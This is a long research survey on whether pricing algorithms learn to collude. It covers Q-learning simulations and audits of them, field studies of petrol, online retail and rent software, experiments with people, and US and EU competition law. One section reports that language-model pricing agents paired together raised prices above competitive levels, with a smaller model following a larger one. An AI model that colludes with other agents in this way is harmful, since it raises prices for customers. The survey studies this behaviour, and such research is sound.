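The index fell as predicted, and the differences between pairs almost disappeared, with a standard deviation below 0.003 on the two finest grids. The final index on those grids was 0.23 or 0.24, which means a price of about 1.58. This is also the best price against a rival that prices at random, and in the standard set-up the table's starting values favour it. The programs with fine grids had therefore probably learned very little, so their prices are poor evidence of what fully trained programs would do. In the 2020 experiment, where sessions continued until the policies were stable, programs with 100 prices still had a profit gain of 70%, compared with about 37% for two firms charging 1.58.

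### Replies to the audit

Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their 2020 sessions passed an equilibrium check, which required each program to play a best reply to the other's policy. The share was about two-thirds when prices were constant, but only 2.5% when they moved in cycles of three or more rounds. These results appear at first to contradict the audit, in which only one of 1,024 pairs passed.

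Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two checks measure different things. As they understand it, the 2020 procedure changes a program's price in one round, assumes the program follows its own policy afterwards, and covers only the states that occur in normal play. A firm could pass this check and still gain by departing from its policy for many rounds. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of *linear* equations, which fits their reading, because letting the firm choose the best price in every later round would put a maximum into the equations and make them nonlinear.

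The sizes of the losses are also compatible. In the 2020 experiment, programs lost an average of 0.2% of discounted profit through imperfect replies in normal play, but 1.8% across all 225 states. At δ = 0.95, the discounted weights of all future rounds sum to 20, so a plan that improves on the program's policy by 0.875% of total profit in every round gains 17.5% overall. Running both checks on the same tables would show whether this is the full explanation.

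Part of the gap comes from differences in training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after a fixed two million rounds and reset the prices every 10,000 rounds, whereas the 2020 sessions ran without resets until the policies were stable. The audit retrained five pairs under the 2020 rules. In all five, the usual pattern followed a price cut and a one-round cut was unprofitable, but the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. This suggests that longer training narrows the gap without closing it, though five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

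The rematching result also depends on freezing the programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs with learning on and random exploration off. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level. The programs settled there in less than a tenth of the time they had first taken. Switching exploration back on restored the original profit gain.

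The rematched programs recovered quickly because they no longer had to wait for each other's random pricing to fade, so the quick recovery does not show that they had kept anything useful from their old partnership. Even so, recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, and with hourly pricing, 10,000 rounds last more than a year. New partners therefore disrupt collusion for a long time but do not prevent it if the programs can keep learning.

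### What is settled for Q-learning and open for deep algorithms

Both the original experiment and the later audit found that, for tabular Q-learning in the standard logit market, a one-round price cut usually provokes low prices and loses money. But the audit also found that in almost every pair, at least one firm still had a profitable deviation that the threat of low prices did not deter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence "incomplete" because the collusion is genuine with respect to a one-round cut but spurious with respect to the best deviation. They did not test other discount factors, other forms of demand or neural-network algorithms.

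The evidence that deep algorithms punish price cuts is much weaker. Calvano and colleagues cite Frick's actor-critic programs as an example of genuine collusion, but Frick tested only short price cuts, and most of these cuts were slightly profitable. Grondin and colleagues, who worked with DQN, warn that behaviour resembling punishment does not show that a program understands punishment or intends to collude.

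Forced price rises, scripted rivals and new partners would all work as tests for DQN, PPO and SAC. The argument about 225 states would not apply to continuous prices, because the programs might never reach exactly the same pair of prices twice. A researcher also could not calculate the best reply by solving the equation for every state, but could instead freeze a trained program and train a new one against it. If the new program earns more than the old partner did, a profitable deviation exists. If it doesn't, there may still be a profitable deviation that it did not find.

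A neural network might also respond differently to unfamiliar prices, because it applies what it has learned about similar prices. This could help a punishment rule work against new rivals, or it could lead the program to charge high prices whatever its rival does.

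## Do the simulation results carry over to real markets?

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. In the standard duopoly, costs never change, each firm can supply any number of customers, no firm enters or leaves, and firms choose only their prices. Random demand and extra firms usually lower the profit gain in these experiments but don't eliminate it. Two studies from 2025 change the market more fundamentally, and several field studies examine the prices of real sellers.

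### Limited stock and a selling deadline

An airline has a fixed number of seats on each flight and must sell them before departure. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) tests pairs of programs on this problem in the logit market. Each selling season lasts 20 rounds with up to 1,000 customers per round, and each firm starts with 8,800 units, or 440 per round.

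At the Nash price for unlimited stock, 1.473, each firm would sell about 470 units per round and run out early. The Nash price therefore rises to 1.693 when stock is limited. The monopoly price stays at 1.925, because each firm sells only 365 units per round at that price. Scarcity alone thus closes about half of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. It also makes collusion less valuable, since monopoly profit is only about 11% higher than Nash profit, compared with about 50% when stock is unlimited.

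The deadline should make collusion impossible in theory, because firms that know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in any round. The programs did not reason this far. Over the final tenth of training, PPO had an average collusion index of 0.43 and DQN one of 0.23. (The index is the profit gain, reduced when the two firms' gains are unequal.)

These scores are weak evidence by themselves, because nearly all of the permitted prices are above the Nash price. By a rough calculation, two firms that price at random would score about 0.4. Price changes during training are more informative. Both algorithms first learned to price competitively, and their prices rose only as exploration faded and each rival became more predictable.

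PPO's conflicting results in the standard logit market suggested that it might start with high prices and later learn to undercut. But in the airline market, its prices started low and rose within 1,000 seasons, or 20,000 rounds.

The trained DQN programs raised their prices during the season, and both cut them near the end, when little time was left for punishment. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments kept prices high before then. Their deviation test gives this conclusion only modest support. When they forced one firm to change its price early or midway through the season, its rival hardly reacted and the deviating firm broke even.

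The algorithms colluded more when seasons were longer and less when stocks were smaller. If each season is one daily departure, training would take almost three years for PPO and 137 years for DQN, which trained for 50,000 seasons. An airline could learn faster by pooling data from many flights, but pooling might prevent collusion. When Friedrich and colleagues trained PPO on data from several markets running in parallel, it tended to compete.

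### Sellers that also bid for advertising

Sellers on a platform such as Amazon choose a price and also bid for the sponsored places at the top of the search results. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) have two Q-learning programs make both decisions in the logit market. A share θ of customers look only at the one sponsored product, and the rest compare both. Each program chooses from fifteen prices and ten bids, based on both firms' last prices and its own last bid. Its table has one cell for each combination of these choices and past values, or 337,500 cells.

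When every customer compares both products (θ = 0), the programs charge about 1.70, above the Nash price of 1.47. As θ rises, the programs eventually charge less than competing firms would.

This happens because competing sellers bid up the sponsored place and pass some of the expense on to customers. A single owner of both products would bid nothing, because the auction only decides which of its own products appears first. Programs that learn to bid less have lower costs, which makes a lower price more profitable. If nobody looks past the sponsored product (θ = 1), a joint owner would charge about 1.80, while competition in prices and bids can push the price up to 2.1.

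Zhao and Berman prove that the fully collusive price falls below the competitive price when θ is high enough. They expect the result to hold for any learning algorithm that sets both prices and bids, because its prices should lie between these two benchmarks. But the proof covers only the benchmarks, and programs that learned to compete would bid high and charge the higher, competitive price. Even the Q-learning programs captured only 30–40% of the possible profit gain in the range of θ where customers benefited, compared with about 80% at θ = 0.

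The platform loses advertising revenue but earns more commission because sales increase. Raising the minimum bid works poorly as a response because it leads the programs to bid even lower. Raising the commission rate works better, and prices remain below the competitive level.

To look for this pattern in practice, Zhao and Berman collected prices for more than 2 million Amazon products between April 2024 and April 2025. Greater use of algorithms was associated with higher prices where customers searched widely and lower prices where they searched little. This fits the model, but the data are correlational and the measure of algorithm use is crude. A seller counts as using an algorithm if its price is sufficiently correlated with the market average. Such a correlation could also come from shared costs, and it does not show that any of the software learns.

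### German petrol stations

The most influential field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public database in real time, which gives researchers detailed data and lets rivals monitor each other.

The database does not record which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the final method in a 2023 summary with the same title. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two of these fell within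 four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their margins. The study therefore predicts each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that adopted, since a brand's head office may subsidise the software. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

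The effect depended on local competition. In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues compared areas with two stations. Margins did not change if only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but they were 3.2 cents per litre higher, or about 38%, if both did. A 2020 draft put the increase at 28%, a figure that is still in circulation. The final version also covers areas with three stations and reports an increase of almost 40% where all stations adopted.

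A brand might have changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software, which would make the software's effect look larger than it was. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations with no local competitor, where the 2021 draft found no significant increase. Weaker competition is therefore a better explanation than improved forecasting or a brand-wide price rise.

It is less clear whether the software learned to collude. The 2021 draft gives two pieces of evidence that it did. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, and stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. The faster reactions are partly a result of the method, which uses speed of response to help identify adopters. However, stations did not become more likely to follow a rival's price increase, and the method does not explain why only their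 response to cuts changed.

The delay is consistent with learning, but it is shorter than the simulations would suggest. Frick notes that stations changed prices about once an hour on average, so a year is fewer than 9,000 rounds. Q-learning programs usually need hundreds of thousands of rounds, and Frick's SAC programs needed about 50,000. Software vendors say they train their programs on historical data, which could explain some of the difference.

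People can also take this long to coordinate. Frick cites a 2019 study by Byrne and de Roos in which collusion among petrol retailers developed over a similar period. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers that went through three years of price wars and experiments before settling on a system of price signals that raised profits for all of them. A gradual rise in margins is therefore not a distinctive sign of machine learning.

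The vendors advertise machine learning and say that a large majority of their customers let the programs run without human intervention. But Clark and Ershov could not observe the programs or whether competing stations used the same one. Harrington (2024) writes that software from a single vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Learning could plausibly explain the higher margins in this market, but so could a shared pricing rule.

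### Simple rules, fast reactions and shared data

Most pricing software may not learn. According to a 2025 survey by Calzolari and Hanspach, 27% of companies that sell repricing software to online merchants describe their algorithms as self-learning. Other field studies show how simpler software can affect prices.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices from five large online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart.com, that changed prices at different speeds. Some could change prices within the hour, others once a day or once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The fast retailers appeared to follow fixed rules based on their rivals' prices.

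A slow retailer knows that a faster rival will soon undercut any price it sets. It gains little from cutting its price, so it charges more, which lets the fast retailer charge more too. The logit example with a fixed price of 1.64 works the same way, and both firms earn more without either punishing the other. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown warn that a fast algorithm can look competitive because its owner charges less than its rivals, even while it raises prices across the market.

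Speed can have a stronger effect when the faster firm also makes a lasting commitment to a pricing rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that one such firm can force prices above the competitive level even when its rival cares only about current profit. In simulations, prices reach this outcome quickly when the rival uses a learning rule. The German results do not fit this theory well, because margins there did not change when only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The theory may still apply to online retail, where differences in speed are much larger.

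On Amazon, pricing software first made competition tougher. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers cut their prices by about 17% when they started using repricing tools, and market prices fell by about 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, such a strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. If both effects occurred in the same market, one after the other, its price would end up roughly where it began, but the two estimates may not apply to the same markets.

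The resulting cycles look like those in Klein's Q-learning experiment, but people designed these strategies to restore high prices. The cycles are still fairly rare, but Musolff's model predicts that if the available software stays the same, they could become much more common, with an average price equal to the monopoly price.

Another possibility is that competitors use the same vendor's pricing software, as landlords often do. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tested which model of landlords' behaviour best explained US rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. The data favoured a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit, which raises rents by an average of $25 a month per apartment. The software also made rents more responsive, lowering them in downturns and raising them in recoveries.

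Firms can maximise joint profits without a program that discovers collusion by trial and error. One vendor, RealPage, has more than 80% of the market, so it can coordinate prices through a shared rule. Shared data can also change rents without collusion, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. A landlord who learns that local demand is strong may raise the rent for that reason alone.

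In a 2026 article for PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggest that the $25 is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. A landlord with few empty apartments cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so coordination has less competition to remove. Limited stock reduces the value of collusion in the airline simulation for much the same reason.

### When people decide whether to use the software

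Most simulations assume that both firms let a program set their prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people choose whether to do so. They paired 300 laboratory participants in a market with identical products, no costs and customers who would pay up to 4. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5. The Nash prices were 0, 1 and 2, and the monopoly price was 4. Participants played five repeated games, usually with a new partner, and each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another.

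The algorithm was a Q-learning program that the researchers had trained and then frozen. It had learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. Two copies playing each other always charged the monopoly price, and no rival could earn more by undercutting. Participants knew how the algorithm had performed in an earlier experiment and practised against it.

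One group of 100 set prices by hand. Another could hand all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game. The third could get price recommendations from it and override them. The market price is the lower of the two firms' prices, and the table gives its average.

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| **People only** | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| **Full delegation available** | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| **Recommendations available** | 2.09 | 2.22 |

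By the fifth game, people without access to the algorithm had learned to collude better than people with access. In the full-delegation group, participants chose the algorithm only 53% of the time, so it often faced a human. In about a third of these mixed markets, the human repeatedly charged 3 against the algorithm's 4, then charged 1 for a round to restore cooperation. This earned the human 105 per round on average, less than the 120 from cooperating, but the algorithm's owner earned only 15. Normann and colleagues think these participants wanted to beat their opponent. Owners who earned so little had good reason not to use the algorithm again.

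Participants who could override the algorithm chose it 82% of the time but often ignored its advice. After a price cut, it recommended a price of 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round. Many participants charged more instead, which prolonged the punishment.

Other experiments show that the software's design affects prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), a menu of ready-made pricing rules raised prices, while access to a language-model adviser alone had no significant effect. In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, which studied markets with three sellers, recommendations with mild punishments lowered prices. Recommendations that formed an equilibrium of the repeated game led to a wider range of outcomes, some of them more collusive.

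### Language models as pricing agents

A firm could also ask a language model to set its prices. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the logit duopoly. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they did 21 runs of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. One set stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices ended above the Nash price with both sets, but were higher with the first.

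Later models can behave very differently depending on what they are told to value. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents told to be patient raised prices by 57% with GPT-5-mini and by 22% with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5-mini agents told to care only about current profit lowered prices by 29%. A simple instruction not to collude brought prices down to about 1.03–1.05, close to cost and below the Nash price. Pairing a large model with a small one did not prevent collusion, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price.

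Language-model agents reach high prices by a different process from Q-learning. A language model already has general knowledge about pricing, and its weights stay fixed during the experiment. It adapts by reading a record of recent rounds, which *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes as a rolling window. With hourly pricing, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, so the objection that learning takes decades does not apply. But high prices from language models are not evidence that trial-and-error learning works faster than previously thought.

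### Which inferences the evidence supports

The field studies support the general claim that pricing software can weaken competition without an explicit agreement between firms. They also support the simulations' finding that the outcome depends on both firms' software, since margins in Germany were higher when both stations adopted it. Consistent with this, a collusive algorithm failed when it played against people in the laboratory. A simulation of two identical programs is therefore a poor guide to a market where only one firm uses such a program or managers often intervene.

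The size of the effect does not carry over. In the main Q-learning experiment, the price of 1.77 gives a margin over cost 63% higher than the margin at the Nash price. For Frick's SAC programs, the increase is about 18%. The German increase of 38% lies between them, but this is weak evidence that the results agree, because the simulations measure the distance from the Nash price, while the petrol study measures the change from prices that people had set. Those people may already have been pricing above the competitive level, as people did in the delegation experiment.

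A rise in prices after firms adopt software also does not show that the software learned to collude. Only the petrol study has evidence that points towards learning, and a shared rule or ordinary coordination between managers could explain much of it. Clark and Ershov propose a census of the software petrol stations use, which would at least show whether competing stations bought the same program. Researchers would need access to a program to find out whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

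## Does competition law reach algorithms that learn to collude on their own?

Competition law probably does not reach algorithms that learn to collude on their own in most cases. The main competition rules in the United States and the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors, and two programs that separately learn to charge high prices have not made an agreement in any sense courts have recognised so far. Recent rulings and new laws on pricing algorithms have changed this very little, because nearly all of them concern competitors that share software or data.

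### Why an agreement matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against price fixing, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, but they presume that price fixing between competitors is unreasonable, so an agreement to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect on the market. High prices set without an agreement do not violate Section 1, however much they cost customers.

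The agreement does not have to be in writing. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes it with phrases such as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone are not enough, because competitors often follow each other's prices independently. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal. Plaintiffs also need what courts call plus factors, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a competing firm, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two may prove little, since each firm has its own reason not to start a price war.

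Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Schlechtinger and colleagues, who added a legal analysis to their simulation, explain that a concerted practice requires a minimum of coordination, later conduct on the market and a causal link between the two. The firms need not promise each other anything, as long as they reduce their normal uncertainty about what the other will do. But they must have at least indirect contact, because the law allows each firm to adapt to the behaviour it observes or expects from its competitors.

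What economists call tacit collusion is therefore usually legal under both rules. (US courts also speak of tacit agreements, which can be illegal. They mean real agreements that nobody put into words.)

### Software that carries out a human agreement

Liability is clearest when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly violate" Section 1 if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's price recommendations, even if each hotel could override the software. The court cited a 1960 case in which car dealers broke the law by agreeing on a price list and circulating it as a starting point for sales, although the list bound nobody.

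The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach. A firm cannot escape liability for illegal coordination by pointing out that an algorithm set its prices, because the firm controls the algorithm, much as it controls an employee. This rule doesn't by itself make independent pricing count as coordination.

### Competitors that use the same vendor's software

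The law is less certain when competitors buy the same pricing tool and nobody can show that they agreed to do so. Both appeals courts considered this situation in cases involving hotel software from the same vendor, Cendyn.

In *Gibson*, hotel guests sued Cendyn, a supplier of pricing software, and several hotel companies on the Las Vegas Strip. The software recommended room prices at least daily, and Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. That left only their challenge to the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms, because each hotel could still set its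 own prices.

The court compared the software to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but each still wants to win the others' customers. The comparison fits information about customers better than advice about prices. In the rental data that Calder-Wang and Kim studied, landlords with the same software priced as if they were maximising their joint profit.

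The judges left open whether their analysis would change if a vendor shared confidential information among its clients, and whether a firm may hand binding pricing decisions to a third party. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the court to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026.

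On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived *Cornish-Adebiyi*, a case about casino-hotels in Atlantic City that a lower court had dismissed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

Here the guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, that the software combined them to recommend prices, and that each hotel knew its competitors were doing the same. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. Cendyn allegedly told them to override a price only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did so. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. This is odd for a casino-hotel, which may also lose gambling revenue when a room is empty. The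 judges could think of no explanation other than collusion.

At this stage of a case, however, judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The court did not decide how Cendyn's software works or whether the hotels colluded, and the guests will have to prove both.

Arnold & Porter describe the ruling as a break from the Ninth Circuit, but much of the difference comes from what the plaintiffs alleged. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus among US courts that a claim can survive if the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a vendor confidential data and that the vendor pooled the data to recommend prices. Without such allegations, courts dismiss the claim that the competitors had an agreement.

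Shared data is also central to the litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software. *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) discusses a settlement with the US Justice Department that requires RealPage to stop sharing competitively sensitive information. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the litigation continues. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court allowed a group of states to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords. The District of Columbia also obtained further settlements in a parallel case.

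In Europe, the leading case on shared software is *Eturas*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking system, and its administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. The message counted as the indirect contact that Article 101 requires.

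None of these cases involved separate programs that had learned high prices by trial and error.

### One firm's algorithm reacting to public prices

A firm is unlikely to break competition law by reading its competitors' public prices and letting its own software respond to them. In *Gibson*, the judges wrote that antitrust law does not require a business to ignore information just because its competitors also have it. Under Article 101, firms are likewise free to adapt to the prices they observe.

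This protects some arrangements that make customers pay more. A firm may set a high fixed price because it expects its rival's algorithm to raise its price too. But the firm makes that choice alone, so there is no agreement to prosecute. The same reasoning applies to the online retailers in Brown and MacKay's study, some of which update their prices faster than others.

### Two programs that learn high prices separately

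Now suppose each firm trains its own program on its own profits and its rival's public prices, as in most of the simulations. The firms never communicate, and neither knows what the other's program will do. A plaintiff could show high parallel prices and a motive to charge them, but both are normal in a market with few sellers.

A deviation test would not help the plaintiff much. Evidence that each program punishes price cuts would show that each firm's price depends on how the other is likely to react. Courts call this interdependence and allow it. The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion, which is important to economists, therefore makes little difference under Section 1.

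Evidence about the people who chose the software could matter more. In their experiment, Grondin and colleagues rewarded the software for a rival's market share, which a firm that is really competing has no obvious reason to do. If two competitors both did this, a court might treat it as conduct against their own interests, and messages between their managers would be stronger evidence. But under *Gibson*, it isn't enough that each firm knows its competitors use the same product. Knowing that the other's program tends to keep prices high presumably wouldn't be enough either, although no appeals court has ruled on this.

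US law does have a broader rule in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" without requiring an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an order the commission had issued under this rule against parallel pricing practices among makers of petrol additives. Without an agreement, the court required evidence such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A firm whose program maximises only its own profit could argue that it has a legitimate business reason.

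Schlechtinger and colleagues ask whether Article 101's requirement of contact makes sense for software. People need some contact before they trust a competitor to keep prices high, but a program may learn from thousands of past rounds that its competitor will do so. They also consider whether the reward could count as the channel of communication, since their programs kept prices high even without seeing the rivals' prices.

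They give the obvious reply themselves, that any firm may know its own profit and draw conclusions from it. They leave the question open but doubt that high prices should be legally neutral whenever nobody can detect clear coordination.

The reply seems stronger under current law. If long experience could replace contact, two petrol station managers who had watched each other's signs for years would also be engaging in a concerted practice. Firms would then have little freedom left to adapt to competitors. A court could apply a special rule to software, but nothing in the wording of Article 101 suggests one.

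### Collective dominance in the European Union

Article 102 of the same treaty can apply without an agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission (2026) adopted new guidelines on Article 102 on 3 September 2026. Under these guidelines, collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination, without any agreement or other link between the firms.

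The Commission looks at four factors when it assesses collective dominance. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, and to see whether the others are sticking to it. There must be a credible deterrent against deviating, and outside competitors and customers must be unable to undermine the arrangement. A footnote adds that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. Algorithms from platforms or other third parties may help firms coordinate even when the firms differ, and artificial intelligence may make their behaviour easier to observe. Sharing an algorithm can therefore support a finding of collective dominance, but it doesn't establish one by itself.

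Two separately trained programs could meet several of these conditions. They usually see each other's last prices, and a price cut often leads to low prices in return. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone retaliated, and the prospect of a return to normal competition can be a sufficient deterrent. But the deterrent must be strong enough that each firm believes deviating is against its interest. A defendant could point to the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which found a profitable deviation in almost every pair of programs. Whether punishment keeps prices up could therefore matter here, unlike under Section 1.

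The larger obstacle is that dominance is legal, so the Commission would also have to show an abuse. Its new guidelines cover only conduct that excludes competitors. Two programs that keep prices high do not exclude competitors, and may even attract new ones. Article 102 separately prohibits unfair prices, but a price above the Nash price is not necessarily unfair. Frick's SAC programs, for example, settled on prices about 6% above it.

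The Commission notes that authorities have rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination. Its guidelines on the assessment of abuse bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may use them as guidance (Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority, *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*, 2026).

### New laws on pricing algorithms

Legislators have begun writing rules specifically for pricing software. The table covers two laws in force, one pending federal bill and one abandoned state bill. The last column applies to a case in which two firms trained their programs separately, using only their own profits and public prices.

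| Measure | Status | What it targets | Would it cover the two programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, section 16729** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Conspiracy or coercion involving a shared pricing algorithm | No |
| **New York, section 340-b** | In force since 15 December 2025 | Rent-setting software that uses data from two or more owners | Possibly, for rents only |
| **US Senate bill S. 232** | In committee as of July 2026 | Algorithms that use non-public competitor data | Not by its ban |
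| **California, SB 295** | Defunct | Algorithms that use competitor data | Possibly |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. The data need not be confidential, so two shops with the same repricing tool could be using a common pricing algorithm. They would break this law only if they used the tool as part of a conspiracy or coerced someone into adopting its prices. According to a legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law does not affect businesses with their own proprietary tools.

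An earlier, much broader draft covered any process, including one derived from machine learning, that used "the same or substantially similar data" and performed a substantially similar function, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two Q-learning programs that both take last round's prices and return a new price would fit this description even if the firms had never shared code, but the final definition leaves the programs out.

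One part of the California reform could still help a plaintiff. In federal court, a conspiracy complaint generally has to include facts that rule out independent action, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains. California no longer requires this under its own antitrust law. A case about learned collusion might therefore survive long enough for the plaintiff to obtain the firms' internal records, although the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

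New York's law is narrower in that it applies only to residential rents, but broader in what it treats as an unlawful agreement. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects rents or similar data from at least two owners or managers, processes the data and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove a separate one.

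This definition doesn't require confidential data or a second landlord using the same software. Read literally, it could cover a landlord's own program that collects two competitors' advertised rents and recommends a price. Two separately trained programs might then both be illegal, whether or not they had raised rents. A court could reject this reading, because the section's title refers to "agreements to not compete" and reading a public advertisement may not count as collecting data from an owner. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* lists city bans on rent-setting algorithms in Seattle, Philadelphia, San Francisco and elsewhere.

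The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025), a proposed federal law, would ban pricing algorithms that use non-public competitor data or were trained with it, according to PolicySoup's *S. 232 (119th) Bill Overview*. It would also create a presumption of agreement in cases of algorithm-enabled price fixing. The ban would not apply to a program that learned only from public prices and its own profits. But the bill would also require disclosure when algorithms set or recommend prices, and give the federal authorities a way to ask firms about them, so it could reveal who uses learning software without prohibiting it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

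California's abandoned bill went further. It would have banned any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with competitor data", as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025). If competitor data included public prices, the ban would have covered most of the programs in the simulations, including those that learned to compete.

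Several other recent laws address problems other than algorithmic collusion. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) and Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* report on measures against surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Dillard's *Newsom signs California antitrust law targeting dominant companies* (2026) describes another California law, which targets dominant companies rather than pricing software.

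### Is there a gap, and should legislators close it?

Schlechtinger and colleagues raise the possibility of a regulatory gap. The judges in *Cornish-Adebiyi* noted researchers' warnings that existing antitrust law may not be fully equipped for future technology, and wrote that they did not disagree. The argument for a gap is that customers pay the same high price whether managers agreed on it or two programs learned to charge it, but only the managers' agreement is illegal.

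US enforcers have emphasised how much existing law can do. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department official Daniel Glad presented *Cornish-Adebiyi* as applying familiar principles to new technology. Terziev and Gulker think that targeted regulation is enough and that vague new laws would leave vendors and users unsure what is legal. In their view, whether an algorithm helps or harms customers depends on its data and goals.

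Others worry that broad rules could restrict useful software. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi*, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in a spreadsheet. The judges agreed that courts should not outlaw an industry's use of the same software, but found that the complaint alleged much more. In *Gibson*, the judges feared that a broader rule would stop businesses from hiring the same advisers as their competitors. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that similar concerns about innovation led California to drop its original plan to ban pricing algorithms that rely on non-public competitor data.

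The claim that existing law is sufficient is convincing for shared software, where investigators can look for pooled data and evidence of a common plan. It doesn't address two programs that learn separately, because there may be no plan to find. The concern about restricting useful software is also strongest in that case. A ban on reacting to public prices would also apply to a shop that lowers its prices to match a competitor's. A ban on learning high prices would be hard to obey, since a firm may not be able to predict what its program will learn against a rival's.

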